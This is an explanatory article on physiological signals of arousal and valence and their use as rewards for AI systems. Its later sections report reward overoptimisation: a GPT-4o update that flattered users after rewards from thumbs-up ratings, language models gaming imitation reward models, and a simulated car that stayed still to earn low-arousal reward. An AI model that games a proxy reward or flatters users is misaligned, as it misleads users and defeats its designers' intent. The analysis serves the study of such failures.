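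Pictures of animals give a similar result. Participants in *Early posterior negativity in humans to pictures of snakes and spiders* rated close-up pictures of birds as more pleasant but much less arousing than close-up pictures of spiders. On nine-point scales, the birds scored 6.32 for pleasantness and 1.56 for arousal, while the spiders scored 3.40 for pleasantness and 5.47 for arousal.

Both experiments recorded felt arousal and pleasantness, not choices. If they could choose, some people might look at the spider for longer, just as viewers in Lang and colleagues' experiment spent longer on arousing pictures. But outside the laboratory, people often choose calm. They pay for massages and quiet hotel rooms, and most go to bed every night when they could do something more exciting.

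Whether people choose calm or excitement also depends on their current state. A rested teenager may prefer a roller coaster to a bench in the shade, but prefer the bench after six rides. Someone who is exhausted or in pain may want less arousal than any ride would produce. No fixed level of arousal is best even for one person, so a rule based on a person's preferred level would need updating throughout the day.

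### Wanting without liking

What people or animals choose can also differ from what they enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues separated wanting from liking in rats. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so the researchers used these reactions to measure liking. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain no longer sought food and would have starved without help. But they still licked their lips normally when sugar reached their mouths, which suggests they liked it without wanting it.

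Wanting can also increase without an increase in liking. When researchers electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, some rats ate much more but showed no more signs of liking the food. Berridge concluded that dopamine is important for wanting and much less so for liking. He and Terry Robinson used this distinction to explain how people with an addiction can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or even less.

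Facial reactions are only indirect evidence of pleasure in rats, and people think about their own desires, which rats presumably don't. But the experiments show that the motivation to get something and the reaction to having it can change separately. So someone who keeps going back to a frightening game may want to play it without liking it much.

Gambling may be an example of the same problem in people. Miller and colleagues cite research in which gamblers found anticipating a reward more arousing than receiving it, and a cue that signalled a reward half the time was the most arousing. They compare this to jump scares, which are more effective if the film sometimes builds up to a scare that never comes. Arousal during anticipation does not by itself prove that gamblers want something they don't like, but a heart monitor would give a high reading while the wheel was spinning whether or not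 they would enjoy winning.

Defining preference as choice is awkward here, because a gambler who keeps betting or a viewer who keeps watching would seem to have a preference even if neither was enjoying it. A researcher who checked a bodily signal only against choices might find good agreement and still be measuring something close to compulsion. Checking only against pleasure could lead the researcher to dismiss a signal that predicted choices well.

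### Bodily response without desire

Research on sexual arousal offers some of the clearest evidence that a bodily response can differ from what a person feels. Meredith Chivers and colleagues combined 132 laboratory studies, published between 1969 and 2007, that compared the genital responses of 2,505 women and 1,918 men with how sexually aroused they said they felt. The average correlation was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance in reported arousal that genital response accounted for, about 44% among men and 7% among women.

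Study methods explained some of the difference between men and women. Agreement between genital response and reported arousal depended partly on how varied the sexual material was and on whether people reported their arousal during or after it. A later experiment, *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men*, found a smaller gap, with correlations of 0.57 for men and 0.43 for women. People may also be reluctant to admit to sexual feelings, which could explain some of the disagreement. But people sometimes show a genital response while reporting no arousal, or report arousal without a genital response.

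The studies compared genital response with felt arousal. Even if the two matched perfectly, a genital response would not be evidence of desire or consent. Someone can feel aroused without wanting to have sex with a particular person or at all. Consent is permission that a person gives or withholds. A genital response is involuntary and can occur during unwanted contact, so it cannot override what someone says or show what they would have said.

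Mistaking arousal for consent can do serious harm. In *But Some People Still Think That Men Cannot be Raped*, researchers asked Portuguese judges about a man raped by a woman. Some judges insisted that an erection does not mean a man has consented, but others were less certain. A judge who treated the erection as consent would make the same reverse inference as a designer who treats a racing heart as approval, with far worse consequences for the victim.

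People's behaviour can differ from both their bodily response and what they feel. *Interoception and sexual response in women with low sexual desire* notes that in fear and anxiety, the three often occur at different times. Someone can walk calmly across a high bridge while their heart pounds, or refuse to cross it when their heart hasn't yet reacted.

### Desires that people disown

People can also want something and wish they didn't want it. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who writes about how the brain produces motivation, offers an explanation in *Valence & Normativity*. He uses "valence" differently from Russell, to mean a signal that the brain attaches to a thought and that determines whether the thought leads to action. If the thought of getting out of bed has positive valence, a person will probably get up. If it has negative valence, another thought will replace it, probably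 one that involves staying in bed.

In Byrnes's account, the signal depends on which part of a plan a person is thinking about. Going to the gym may be appealing as a way to keep a New Year's resolution and unappealing as an hour in a cold, noisy room. Similarly, someone might be eager to visit a haunted house when thinking about a night out with friends and reluctant when thinking about the man with the chainsaw. Both reactions would be real, but neither would establish how much that person would enjoy the visit.

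Byrnes's main example of a disowned desire is a smoker who wants to quit. The thought of a cigarette has positive valence, so the smoker lights one. But the smoker also sees the urge to smoke as an obstacle to quitting, so the thought of having that urge has negative valence, and the smoker wants to be rid of it. Which desire the smoker acts on at a given moment depends partly on whether they are thinking about the taste of the cigarette or about being a person who smokes.

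His account is a theory of how the brain might work, presented mainly through everyday examples rather than experiments. But the conflict it describes is familiar and does not depend on the theory's details. Even a bodily signal that tracked the urge to smoke perfectly would not show whether the smoker endorsed that urge. A device that supplied a cigarette at every urge would satisfy the smoker's immediate wants but defeat the plan to quit.

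Some horror fans do the opposite and endorse an experience that they do not much enjoy. Researchers have divided fans into "adrenaline junkies", who reported enjoying the experience at the time; "white knucklers", who reported personal growth; and "dark copers", who reported both. A white knuckler might be miserable in a haunted house but still be glad to have gone and recommend it. Their feelings during the visit would therefore not explain why they went.

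Byrnes argues that people's statements about what they endorse are biased towards what sounds good, because speaking is itself an action and people think about how listeners will react. A smoker who announces a plan to quit may be completely sincere, but gets approval immediately and faces the difficulty of quitting later. Likewise, a horror fan who claims to watch for personal growth may be giving the more respectable of two true reasons.

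## Which other signals can separate liked from disliked arousal?

Skin conductance can be equally high in someone who is enjoying a fright and someone who wants it to stop. Researchers have proposed several other signals that might tell the two apart, based on the facial muscles, the startle reflex, blood circulation and the front of the brain. Alpha-amylase, the enzyme from the museum study, is another candidate, although it also rises in situations that involve no particular threat.

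Some of these signals may show valence, while others may show approach motivation, the urge to move towards something. People usually approach what they find pleasant, but an angry person feels bad and may still want to confront whoever caused the anger.

### Facial muscles

The corrugator muscle draws the brows together in a frown, and the zygomaticus major lifts the corners of the mouth in a smile. Researchers record both with electromyography (EMG), which uses electrodes on the skin to detect electrical activity in muscles, even when they contract too slightly to see. Corrugator activity rises when people look at something unpleasant and falls when they look at something pleasant. It could therefore help show whether arousal is pleasant or unpleasant, which skin conductance does not.

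In *Read My Face*, Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues (2020) compared EMG with automatic facial coding, in which software analyses video of a person's face. They showed 43 students 24 pleasant, 24 unpleasant and 12 neutral photographs for three seconds each. The EMG score was zygomaticus activity minus corrugator activity. The software, FaceReader, produced a similar score by subtracting the intensity of unpleasant expressions from that of pleasant ones.

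The table gives the largest difference they found between each pair of categories in any one-second period, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | EMG | Facial coding | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and neutral | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Unpleasant and neutral | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

If the differences between categories were normally distributed, an effect of 0.86 would mean that about 80% of participants had a higher average EMG score for pleasant photographs than for unpleasant ones. For skin conductance, an effect of 0.16 would correspond to about 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. These figures are based on averages over 24 photographs of each kind, and the response to a single photograph would be less reliable.

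When the researchers averaged each photograph's results across all 43 participants, the EMG score correlated at 0.78 with how pleasant people found the photographs, compared with 0.63 for the software and −0.13 for skin conductance. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the 0.78 doesn't measure how well one person's frown indicates how pleasant that person finds a single photograph.

The software was much worse at detecting displeasure. Among the unpleasant photographs, its score had almost no correlation with how unpleasant people found them (−0.07), whereas the EMG score correlated with their ratings at 0.58. Höfling and colleagues suggest that software trained on textbook expressions of anger, disgust and fear may miss spontaneous ones. The software also took about two seconds longer than EMG to detect a difference, so in a fast-moving film it could attribute a reaction to the wrong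 scene. Its separate "arousal" score, which measures overall facial movement, was more closely related to unpleasantness than to felt arousal. Höfling and colleagues tested FaceReader 7.0, and later software may do better.

EMG is harder to use outside a laboratory. Participants had to scrub their skin before the researchers attached electrodes, and people with beards or glasses could not take part. Faces also move for reasons unrelated to pleasure. People frown when they concentrate or squint into the sun, and smile to be polite. Both EMG and the software gave their most positive readings for pictures of animals and babies, so it is unclear how well either would detect the delight of someone screaming on a roller coaster.

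People can also control their faces. When participants tried to reduce or hide a negative emotion, Zaehringer and colleagues found medium-sized effects on the corrugator that were consistent across studies, unlike the effects on autonomic measures. Some of this change is desirable, because a measure of valence should change when someone feels better, but people can also keep a straight face while feeling just as bad.

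### The startle reflex

A sudden loud noise makes people blink. Researchers measure the strength of the blink with EMG electrodes over the muscle around the eye. People tend to blink harder if they are looking at something unpleasant when the noise comes, and less hard if they are looking at something pleasant. A pleasant picture and an unpleasant one can therefore change the blink in opposite directions, even if they are equally arousing. The usual explanation is that blinking is a defensive reflex, and that an unpleasant state has already prepared the body to defend itself.

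The meta-analysis by Zaehringer and colleagues provides indirect evidence that the reflex depends on how people feel, not just on what they are looking at. As with the corrugator, instructions to reduce a negative emotion had medium-sized, consistent effects on the blink, even though participants in both conditions faced the same kind of material. The meta-analysis covered only negative emotions, so it does not show how strongly enjoyment weakens the blink.

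The main drawback of the startle reflex is that measuring it interrupts the experience. Each noise yields one reading, and a loud burst every 20 seconds would change how a viewer responds to a film. In a horror film, the noises would act as extra jump scares. People also get used to repeated noises and blink less, which a researcher could mistake for growing enjoyment. The reflex is more useful in a laboratory, where a researcher could use it to check whether a less intrusive signal tracks valence.

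### Challenge and threat

In 1996 Jim Blascovich and Joe Tomaka proposed a way to separate two states that both raise the heart rate. Their biopsychosocial model applies when people have to perform a task that matters to them, such as an exam or a speech. People are in a state of challenge if they judge that their resources, such as skill and support, at least match the task's demands, and in a state of threat if the demands seem greater.

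The heart beats faster and more forcefully in both challenge and threat, but the circulation differs. In challenge, cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute) rises and the blood vessels relax, which lowers their resistance and delivers more oxygen to the brain and muscles. In threat, cardiac output stays the same or falls, and resistance rises. *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes* (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025) explains that threat concentrates blood in the core of the body in preparation for damage or defeat.

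Suppose two people are about to give a speech, and a heart rate monitor shows the same rise in both, from 60 to 80 beats per minute. At rest, each person's heart pumped 80 millilitres of blood per beat. The first person's heart still does, so cardiac output rises from 4.8 to 6.4 litres per minute. The second person's heart now pumps only 60 millilitres per beat, so output stays at 4.8. Resistance is roughly average blood pressure divided by cardiac output. If blood pressure rises from 96 to 112 millimetres of mercury in both people, resistance falls from 20 to 17.5 in the first and rises to about 23 in the second.

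Researchers often combine the two measures into one index. *A Theory of Challenge and Threat States in Athletes* describes how they convert each person's changes in output and resistance into standard deviations from the group average, then subtract the resistance score from the output score. A high score therefore means that someone looks more challenged than the rest of the group, but if most of the group is terrified, that person may be too.

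Hase and colleagues combined 62 studies with 7,418 participants, who did tasks such as mathematics, darts and competitive video games. People closer to the challenge end performed better, but the effects were small. The index correlated with performance at 0.08 when researchers measured it before the task and at 0.16 when they measured it during the task, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variance in performance. Cardiac output alone was not significantly related to performance. Resistance alone was weakly related to performance in the studies with a low risk of bias (−0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.01).

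Asking people worked at least as well as using sensors. In studies with a low risk of bias, people's own judgements of demands and resources had a correlation of 0.18 with performance. Sensors might still be useful during a task, when questions would be distracting.

Even if the index predicted performance well, it would reflect how able people feel to cope, which can differ from how much they like what they are doing. Someone may feel sure of finishing a tax return but hate doing it, or love skiing but feel unable to cope with the slope. Hase and colleagues associate challenge with approach motivation and threat with avoidance, so the pattern may contain some information about whether people want to approach or avoid a task. But their meta-analysis covered performance and did not test whether people enjoyed the task or would choose to do it again. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention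 to an esports context* describes the cardiovascular response and reported feelings as only "loosely coupled".

The model also predicts little about most recreational fear, because someone riding a roller coaster or watching a film has no task to perform. Blood vessel resistance might still differ between people who enjoy a ride and people who hate it, but Siegel and colleagues found almost no data on resistance during fear.

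### Frontal EEG asymmetry

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Frontal asymmetry is the difference in alpha waves (about 8 to 13 cycles a second) between the left and right sides of the front of the head. *Electroencephalography Correlates of Well-Being Using a Low-Cost Wearable System* explains that alpha waves tend to be stronger where the brain is less active, so more alpha on the right suggests more activity on the left. The usual score is the natural logarithm of alpha power on the right minus that on the left. If the power is 12 on the right and 10 on the left, the score is about 0.18, which suggests more activity on the left.

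Researchers disagree about what the score means. One interpretation, originally from the psychologist Richard Davidson, is that activity on the left accompanies positive emotions and activity on the right accompanies negative ones. Others argue that activity on the left reflects approach motivation, whether or not the person feels good. The two interpretations lead to the same prediction for a person enjoying a meal, but opposite predictions for an angry person who wants a fight. They would also lead to opposite predictions for someone who dreads a roller coaster but is determined to ride it.

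*A framework for application of consumer neuroscience in pro-environmental behavior change interventions* describes an experiment with film clips in which one pair of electrodes distinguished positive emotions from negative ones, and another pair nearby distinguished positive emotions from neutral ones. This is encouraging, but if people wanted to approach what they enjoyed, the signal could reflect either enjoyment or the desire to approach. The useful pair may also depend on the comparison, and researchers who try several pairs will sometimes find a difference by chance.

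Subtracting one side from the other can also make the score unreliable, meaning that repeated measurements disagree. If both sides are equally variable and equally reliable, the reliability of their difference is

(reliability of each side − correlation between sides) ÷ (1 − correlation between sides)

As an invented example, suppose each side has a reliability of 0.95 and the sides correlate at 0.90 because some people have strong alpha waves everywhere. The reliability of the difference is then 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5, so half of the variation in the score is measurement error even though each recording is highly reliable. The reliability of real scores is disputed. Researchers were still investigating it in 2021, when Metzen, Genç and colleagues published *Frontal and parietal EEG alpha asymmetry*, a large study of short-term reliability on different EEG systems.

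Another problem is that blinking and frowning produce electrical signals near the frontal electrodes that can be much larger than the brain's own. A device that seems to detect displeasure from brain activity might therefore be partly detecting frowning.

### Which signals predict advertising success?

Most of these studies compare a signal with people's ratings. Advertisers have a reason to compare signals with sales, which result from choices. *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues, 2015) made this comparison using 37 30-second television advertisements and 277 participants. One group of 186 participants answered survey questions about the advertisements. Three other groups of about 30 each watched them while researchers recorded a different type of signal from each group: eye movements and bodily responses, EEG, or functional magnetic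 resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain.

For 26 of the advertisements, the researchers had estimates of advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. With an elasticity of 0.1, for example, 10% more advertising would increase sales by about 1%. They tested how well each type of measure predicted the elasticities.

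Survey answers were by far the best predictors. Adding them to a model that included only the company behind each advertisement raised the adjusted R² (the share of variance explained, with a penalty for using more predictors) by 72%. When the researchers added each of the other types of measure to the survey answers, only fMRI significantly improved the prediction, while skin conductance, heart rate and breathing did not. The strongest fMRI predictor was activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in the motivation to obtain rewards.

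With only 26 advertisements, the study could have missed useful signals. Some of the elasticities were very uncertain, and the buyers were not the people tested in the laboratory. An advertisement can also increase sales by reminding people that a product exists, without changing what they like. So the results don't rule out a link between bodily signals and preference, but they give advertisers little reason to replace a questionnaire with a skin conductance sensor.

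Across the 26 advertisements, activity in the ventral striatum had almost no correlation with how much people said they liked an advertisement (−0.03). This is compatible with Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, since a viewer can find an advertisement amusing without wanting the product. Frontal asymmetry correlated more strongly with skin conductance (0.39) than with liking (0.13), so it may be closer to a measure of arousal than of pleasure. But the study's 17 measures give 136 possible correlations, and about seven of those would reach significance by chance. The correlation between asymmetry and skin conductance was only just significant, so it could easily be one of them.

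People's hearts slowed more during advertisements they liked (a correlation of 0.37), which Venkatraman and colleagues attribute to greater attention. But when Bradley and colleagues and Cuve and colleagues showed people photographs, the heart slowed more for unpleasant ones. A designer who relied on the photograph studies could therefore mistake liking for dislike when testing advertisements. The studies measured slowing in different ways, but attention would explain both results, since people attend closely to both unpleasant photographs and entertaining advertisements.

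Later work suggests that the best measure depends on what the advertiser wants to predict. Chan (2023), in *Neural Signals of Video Advertisement Liking*, found that brain activity, especially activity associated with social and emotional responses, was better than participants' own ratings at predicting how much other people would like an advertisement. The study predicted liking rather than sales. Temple University (2022) describes a follow-up by Venkatraman with the market research company Ipsos, and notes that some advertisements may not prompt an immediate purchase but may help viewers recognise the brand later in a shop. A signal that predicts recognition would be useful to an advertiser but might not indicate what people prefer.

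### Why valence can miss preference

Even a perfect measure of valence would not always predict what people choose. Vujovic, Opitz and colleagues (2014), in *Cut! that's a wrap*, give the example of a frightened hospital patient who has an urge to leave but stays for an unpleasant procedure in order to get well. A sensor on the patient's face would detect only the displeasure.

Suppose the procedure is worth −3 while it lasts and +10 in better health afterwards, and refusing it is worth 0. The patient chooses the procedure because its total value is 7. A system that maximised pleasantness at each moment would refuse it, because 0 is better than −3. Recording more often or more accurately would not help, because the benefit comes after the recording ends and the patient may feel none of it during the procedure. The same problem applies to exercise, exam revision and a "white knuckler's" visit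 to a haunted house.

Valence can also fail to predict choices when there is no later benefit. Vujovic and colleagues showed 58 students 30 negative and 30 neutral photographs for up to 12 seconds each. The students could press a key to make a photograph disappear, though the key worked only about half the time. Corrugator activity was higher for the negative photographs (p = 0.018), as expected if it tracks valence. But the students tried to remove 45% of the negative photographs and 48% of the neutral ones, a difference that was not significant.

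The students' reasons explain why. When they ended a negative photograph, they usually said it had upset them (69% of the time), and when they ended a neutral one, they usually said they were bored (86%). When they let a negative photograph stay, they usually said it interested them (76%). A designer who treated frowning as a sign that students wanted to stop would have removed many photographs that they chose to keep looking at.

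The choice was minor because ending a photograph only replaced it with a blank screen for a few seconds. More people might end the photographs if they had something better to do. The study also included no pleasant photographs, which people might have kept on screen far more often. Vujovic and colleagues asked the students how much they liked horror films, but the paper does not report the answers. Those answers might have helped show whether horror fans frown less at frightening pictures or frown and keep watching.

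Arousal helped predict the choices once the type of photograph was known. Students tried to end 58% of the more arousing negative photographs and 41% of the less arousing ones. With neutral photographs, they tried to end fewer of the more arousing ones (49%) than of the less arousing ones (60%). So a valence signal and an arousal signal together might predict choices better than either alone, although neither would detect a later benefit.

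The table lists what each signal seems to carry and the main way it could mislead someone who used it to infer liking.

| Signal | What it mainly carries | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Intensity | Anything new, demanding or important |
| Slowing of the heart | Attention, and valence in some settings | Interest in unpleasant things |
| Facial muscle activity (EMG) | Valence | Concentration and deliberate expressions |
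| Automatic facial coding | Valence, mainly for pleasant reactions | Displeasure that doesn't look like a textbook expression |
| Startle reflex | Valence | Getting used to the noise, which also disrupts the experience |
| Cardiac output and blood vessel resistance | Approach, during tasks that matter to the person | Confidence in being able to cope |
| Frontal EEG asymmetry | Valence or approach (disputed) | Facial movement and measurement error |
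| Ventral striatum activity (fMRI) | Approach | Wanting something without liking it |

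## What happens when bodily responses are used as rewards for AI systems?

When reinforcement learning uses people's bodily responses as rewards, the designers must choose which responses count as good. Some have decided in advance that arousal is bad, or that a certain amount of it is right. Others have trained a program to interpret responses, using examples whose meaning they already knew.

### A car that learned to avoid arousal

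In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) taught a simulated car to drive through a maze, partly by rewarding it for avoiding situations that arouse human drivers. A car can also learn from its crashes, but crashes are infrequent and it is hard to tell which earlier action caused them. Drivers often become nervous before they crash, so their bodily responses could provide a warning sooner and more often.

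Four licensed drivers, two men and two women, each spent about 20 minutes steering through a virtual maze of walls and ramps. A sensor on one finger recorded pulse amplitude, which falls as arousal rises. In one recording, the amplitude began to fall before the driver hit a wall.

McDuff and Kapoor then trained a neural network to predict pulse amplitude from the driver's view of the maze, on a scale from 0 (most aroused) to 1 (least aroused). It gave low values to scenes such as driving close to a wall or turning in a tight space. After that, the system no longer needed a driver. The car learned from the network's predictions, using the reward

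r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

where r is the reward for the task, such as speed, r̃ is the predicted pulse amplitude, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the balance between them.

As an invented example, suppose racing past a wall gives r = 0.8 and r̃ = 0.2, while creeping along gives r = 0.2 and r̃ = 0.9. With λ = 0.75, racing earns a total reward of 0.65 and creeping earns about 0.38, so the car learns to race. With λ = 0.25, racing earns 0.35 and creeping about 0.73, so it learns to creep.

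The researchers tried three tasks, which were keeping up speed, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. A collision ended the attempt and carried a 10-point penalty. The car learned faster with a mixture of the two rewards than with the task reward alone (λ = 1) or the predicted pulse alone (λ = 0), and values in between, such as 0.25, worked best. When λ was low, the car stayed safe by barely moving. In another test, they started with λ = 0 and raised it towards 1 with each attempt, so that the car learned caution before speed. It then went longer without crashing than with λ fixed at 0.25.

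These results come from a network trained on one driver. It was the least accurate of the four networks, although McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the others. Its typical error was 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for random guesses. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average squared error would be 1/12 higher than that of always guessing 0.5. Always guessing 0.5 would then have had a typical error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network.

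The predicted amplitude lies between 0 and 1, so the car collected more reward the longer it avoided a crash, whatever the network predicted. This alone might explain why the car benefited. McDuff and Kapoor partly addressed this by comparing the network with a reward for distance from the wall, which is also never negative. The network did better, so it probably supplied some useful information about the scene. It would also have helped to compare the network with a constant reward for every moment without a crash.

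### Why the car could not tell stress from excitement

After the drive, McDuff and Kapoor asked the drivers how stressful the task had been, but did not report asking whether anyone had enjoyed it. Two answered "a lot" and two "a little". A driver who loved a fast turn and one who dreaded it could both show the same fall in pulse amplitude, and the network learned only from amplitude, so it would have treated the two turns alike. McDuff and Kapoor describe the signal as an indicator of situations that go with high arousal. They chose to treat that arousal as something to avoid, but the recordings could not show whether a particular driver would agree.

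This may not matter for avoiding collisions. In a maze, drivers are mostly aroused when the car is about to hit something, and the car should avoid hitting things even if the driver is having fun. The designers know from the situation whether to reward or penalize arousal, just as a researcher may know whether the money at stake is a prize or a fine.

The same reward would be a poor choice for a car meant to please its passengers. Someone who likes fast bends would get a dull ride, and enjoying the bends more would not teach the car to take them faster.

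### Rewarding the right amount of arousal

A designer can reward a particular level of arousal instead of treating arousal as good or bad. *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) does this with Go-Blend, a program that learns to play a rally-driving game. Go-Blend uses players' own reports of arousal rather than a bodily signal. Human players marked how aroused they felt during a race, and the researchers averaged the marks of 27 expert players to get a target for each quarter of a second.

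To estimate the arousal of its own driving, the program finds the five most similar moments in the human races and averages the arousal that players marked there, giving closer matches more weight. In the basic version, the reward for each moment is

(1 − |h − t|)²

where h is the estimate and t is the target, both between 0 and 1. If the target is 0.8, an estimate of 0.6 earns 0.64, and so does an estimate of 1. The program therefore gains nothing by making the race more arousing than it was for the experts. Barthet and colleagues also found that the program explored better, and played better, when it preferred to continue from moments where its arousal had matched the players'.

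Go-Blend is meant to imitate players, which doesn't require information about whether they liked being aroused, and the target contains none. A player might have marked high arousal while overtaking a rival or while losing control of the car, and the program would get the same reward for matching either.

### Four clips and two bad rules

Suppose a system has to choose one of four clips for a viewer. Value is how much the viewer likes or dislikes a clip, and arousal is what a perfectly accurate sensor would record.

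| Clip | Value | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Thrill | +2 | 6 |
| Fright | −3 | 8 |
| Calm favourite | +3 | 2 |
| Dull clip | 0 | 1 |

A system that maximises arousal picks the fright, this viewer's worst clip, while one that minimises it picks the dull clip, although two of the others are better. Neither picks the calm favourite. A system given a target arousal level, in the style of Go-Blend, would pick that clip only if the designer already knew to set the target at about 2. If the target were 7, the thrill and the fright would fit it equally well.

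The minimising rule could still pass a test. Value and arousal have a correlation of −0.55 across the four clips, so a designer might conclude that this viewer prefers to be calm. The clip with lower arousal is also the better one in four of the six possible pairs. The rule gets the other two pairs wrong because it ranks the dull clip above both the thrill and the calm favourite. When all four clips are available, it therefore always chooses the dull one, even though two of the others are better.

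### How optimisation finds a proxy's errors

Accuracy on a test measures how well a proxy performs on typical items, but a system that maximises the proxy chooses the items that score highest. An item can score highest because it is good or because its score is too high. The more items the system can search, the more likely it is to find one whose score is far too high. A system that makes its own films or images can find even larger errors, because it can produce material unlike anything in the test.

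Researchers call this problem overoptimisation and have studied it closely in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers often train these with a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the imitations, the imitation gave its answers ever higher scores, but the stand-in's scores for them rose at first and then fell.

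For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the stand-in's score approximately followed

d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting point at d = 10. Someone watching only the imitation's score would see no reason to stop at 5.

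A similar problem occurred in a product in 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter users, and the company withdrew the update. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. A reward based on heart rate could go wrong in the same way, with the added problem that a high reading, unlike a thumbs-up, may mean disapproval.

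The car that barely moved is a small example of the same problem. It earned a good score for low arousal by staying almost still, but it made almost no progress through the maze. The fault was easy to see because the researchers also measured speed and distance. If a film service measured success only by low arousal, it would be harder to notice that the service was calming its viewers by boring them.

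### Learning what a reaction means

Designers can reduce the problem by choosing a signal that gives some indication of valence. McDuff and Kapoor later worked with Dean Zadok on an agent that sought out situations in which people were likely to smile. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that this improved the agent's exploration. But they point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, so they preferred to have a program learn from data what people's reactions mean.

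Reactions like these are implicit feedback, which *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from the explicit feedback that people give deliberately. To learn what implicit feedback means, a program needs each reaction labeled with what the person was reacting to or how they felt about it. To get these labels, Cui and colleagues paid seventeen people to watch a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for collecting a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on what the taxi earned, so the researchers could assume that they wanted it to do well. The viewers knew that a camera was recording their reactions, but not that a program would learn from them.

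Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, watching the recordings with the objects disguised as coloured shapes and ranking the three objects from best to worst. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for random guesses. The researchers averaged 0.21. Only one did significantly better than chance, with a score of 0.57, so the faces contained useful information that most of them struggled to read.

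The program used facial movements and head motion to rank the objects, and it did significantly better than chance on new recordings of the same people (p = 0.0024). Cui and colleagues then let it control the taxi while ten new people watched. In nine sessions, the taxi earned more than one moving at random, and in seven, the program ended up favouring a ranking that would lead to the best driving. They also tried the program on recordings of 14 people watching a robot sort rubbish. Averaged across those people, its ranking of eight robot movements correlated with the correct ranking (τ = 0.70).

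Cui and colleagues do not report measuring arousal, but the payments provide a partial control for it. Collecting a passenger and hitting a parked car changed the viewers' pay by similar amounts, so the two may have been about equally arousing. A program that could detect only the strength of a reaction might identify the roadblock as the minor event, but it could order the other two only by chance. Its ranking would be perfect half the time and reversed the other half, for an average τ of zero. The program's success therefore suggests that it detected some sign of whether an event was good or bad, unless people reacted more strongly to one of the two large events.

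The label is less certain outside the experiment. Paying people makes it reasonable to assume they want the taxi to succeed, but someone watching for fun might enjoy the crashes.

### Brain responses to a robot's mistakes

Several groups have trained robots using error-related potentials, which are changes in the brain's electrical activity that follow a perceived error. This signal seems more promising than heart rate because it is already tied to something going wrong. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used EEG recordings of 12 people who, in an older experiment, had watched a real robot that sometimes did something unexpected. Each two-second recording had a label for whether the robot had made an error.

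The researchers trained a program to recognise the errors and tested it on people whose recordings were not used in training. It was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for some. They then used it to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. The reward included 1 minus the estimated probability of an error, so this part of the reward was 0.8 when the estimated probability was 20%.

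In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of its attempts. An arm that received only the basic rewards for success and penalties for collisions never succeeded, while one that also received a hand-designed reward for following an ideal path succeeded 54% of the time. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 39 percentage points for the first arm and 45 for the third.

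The researchers replayed old EEG recordings as if they were a viewer's responses to the simulated arm. Nobody watched the arm, so its movements could not have caused the brain responses that rewarded them. The experiment is useful for testing whether a robot can learn from an error signal as noisy as real EEG, but it would take live viewers to find out whether people would approve of the arm's movements.

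In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), two of the same researchers and a colleague tested how much weight to give the brain signal in a similar task. They changed the reward from the brain signal to 0.5 minus the probability of an error, so that the arm lost points when an error was likely, and multiplied it by a weight before adding it to the basic reward.

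| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm succeeded less often than without the brain signal but had the fewest collisions. The researchers suggest that the arm became too cautious, much like the car at low values of λ. This result would be expected if training had started to exploit errors in the signal, but the evidence is weak. Success rates again varied widely between runs, and in the earlier study the highest weight, 0.7, had worked best. The two studies calculated the reward differently, so a designer could not rely on either for a safe weight.

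Error-related potentials have a similar problem to arousal, because people may respond to an action that is unexpected rather than unwanted. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched a cursor jump around a grid. Their brain response grew in proportion to how far a jump departed from what they expected. A robot that found a clever shortcut might therefore cause the same response as one that made a mistake. The recordings that Kim and colleagues used were labelled only as error or non-error, so neither robot study could separate bad surprises from good ones.

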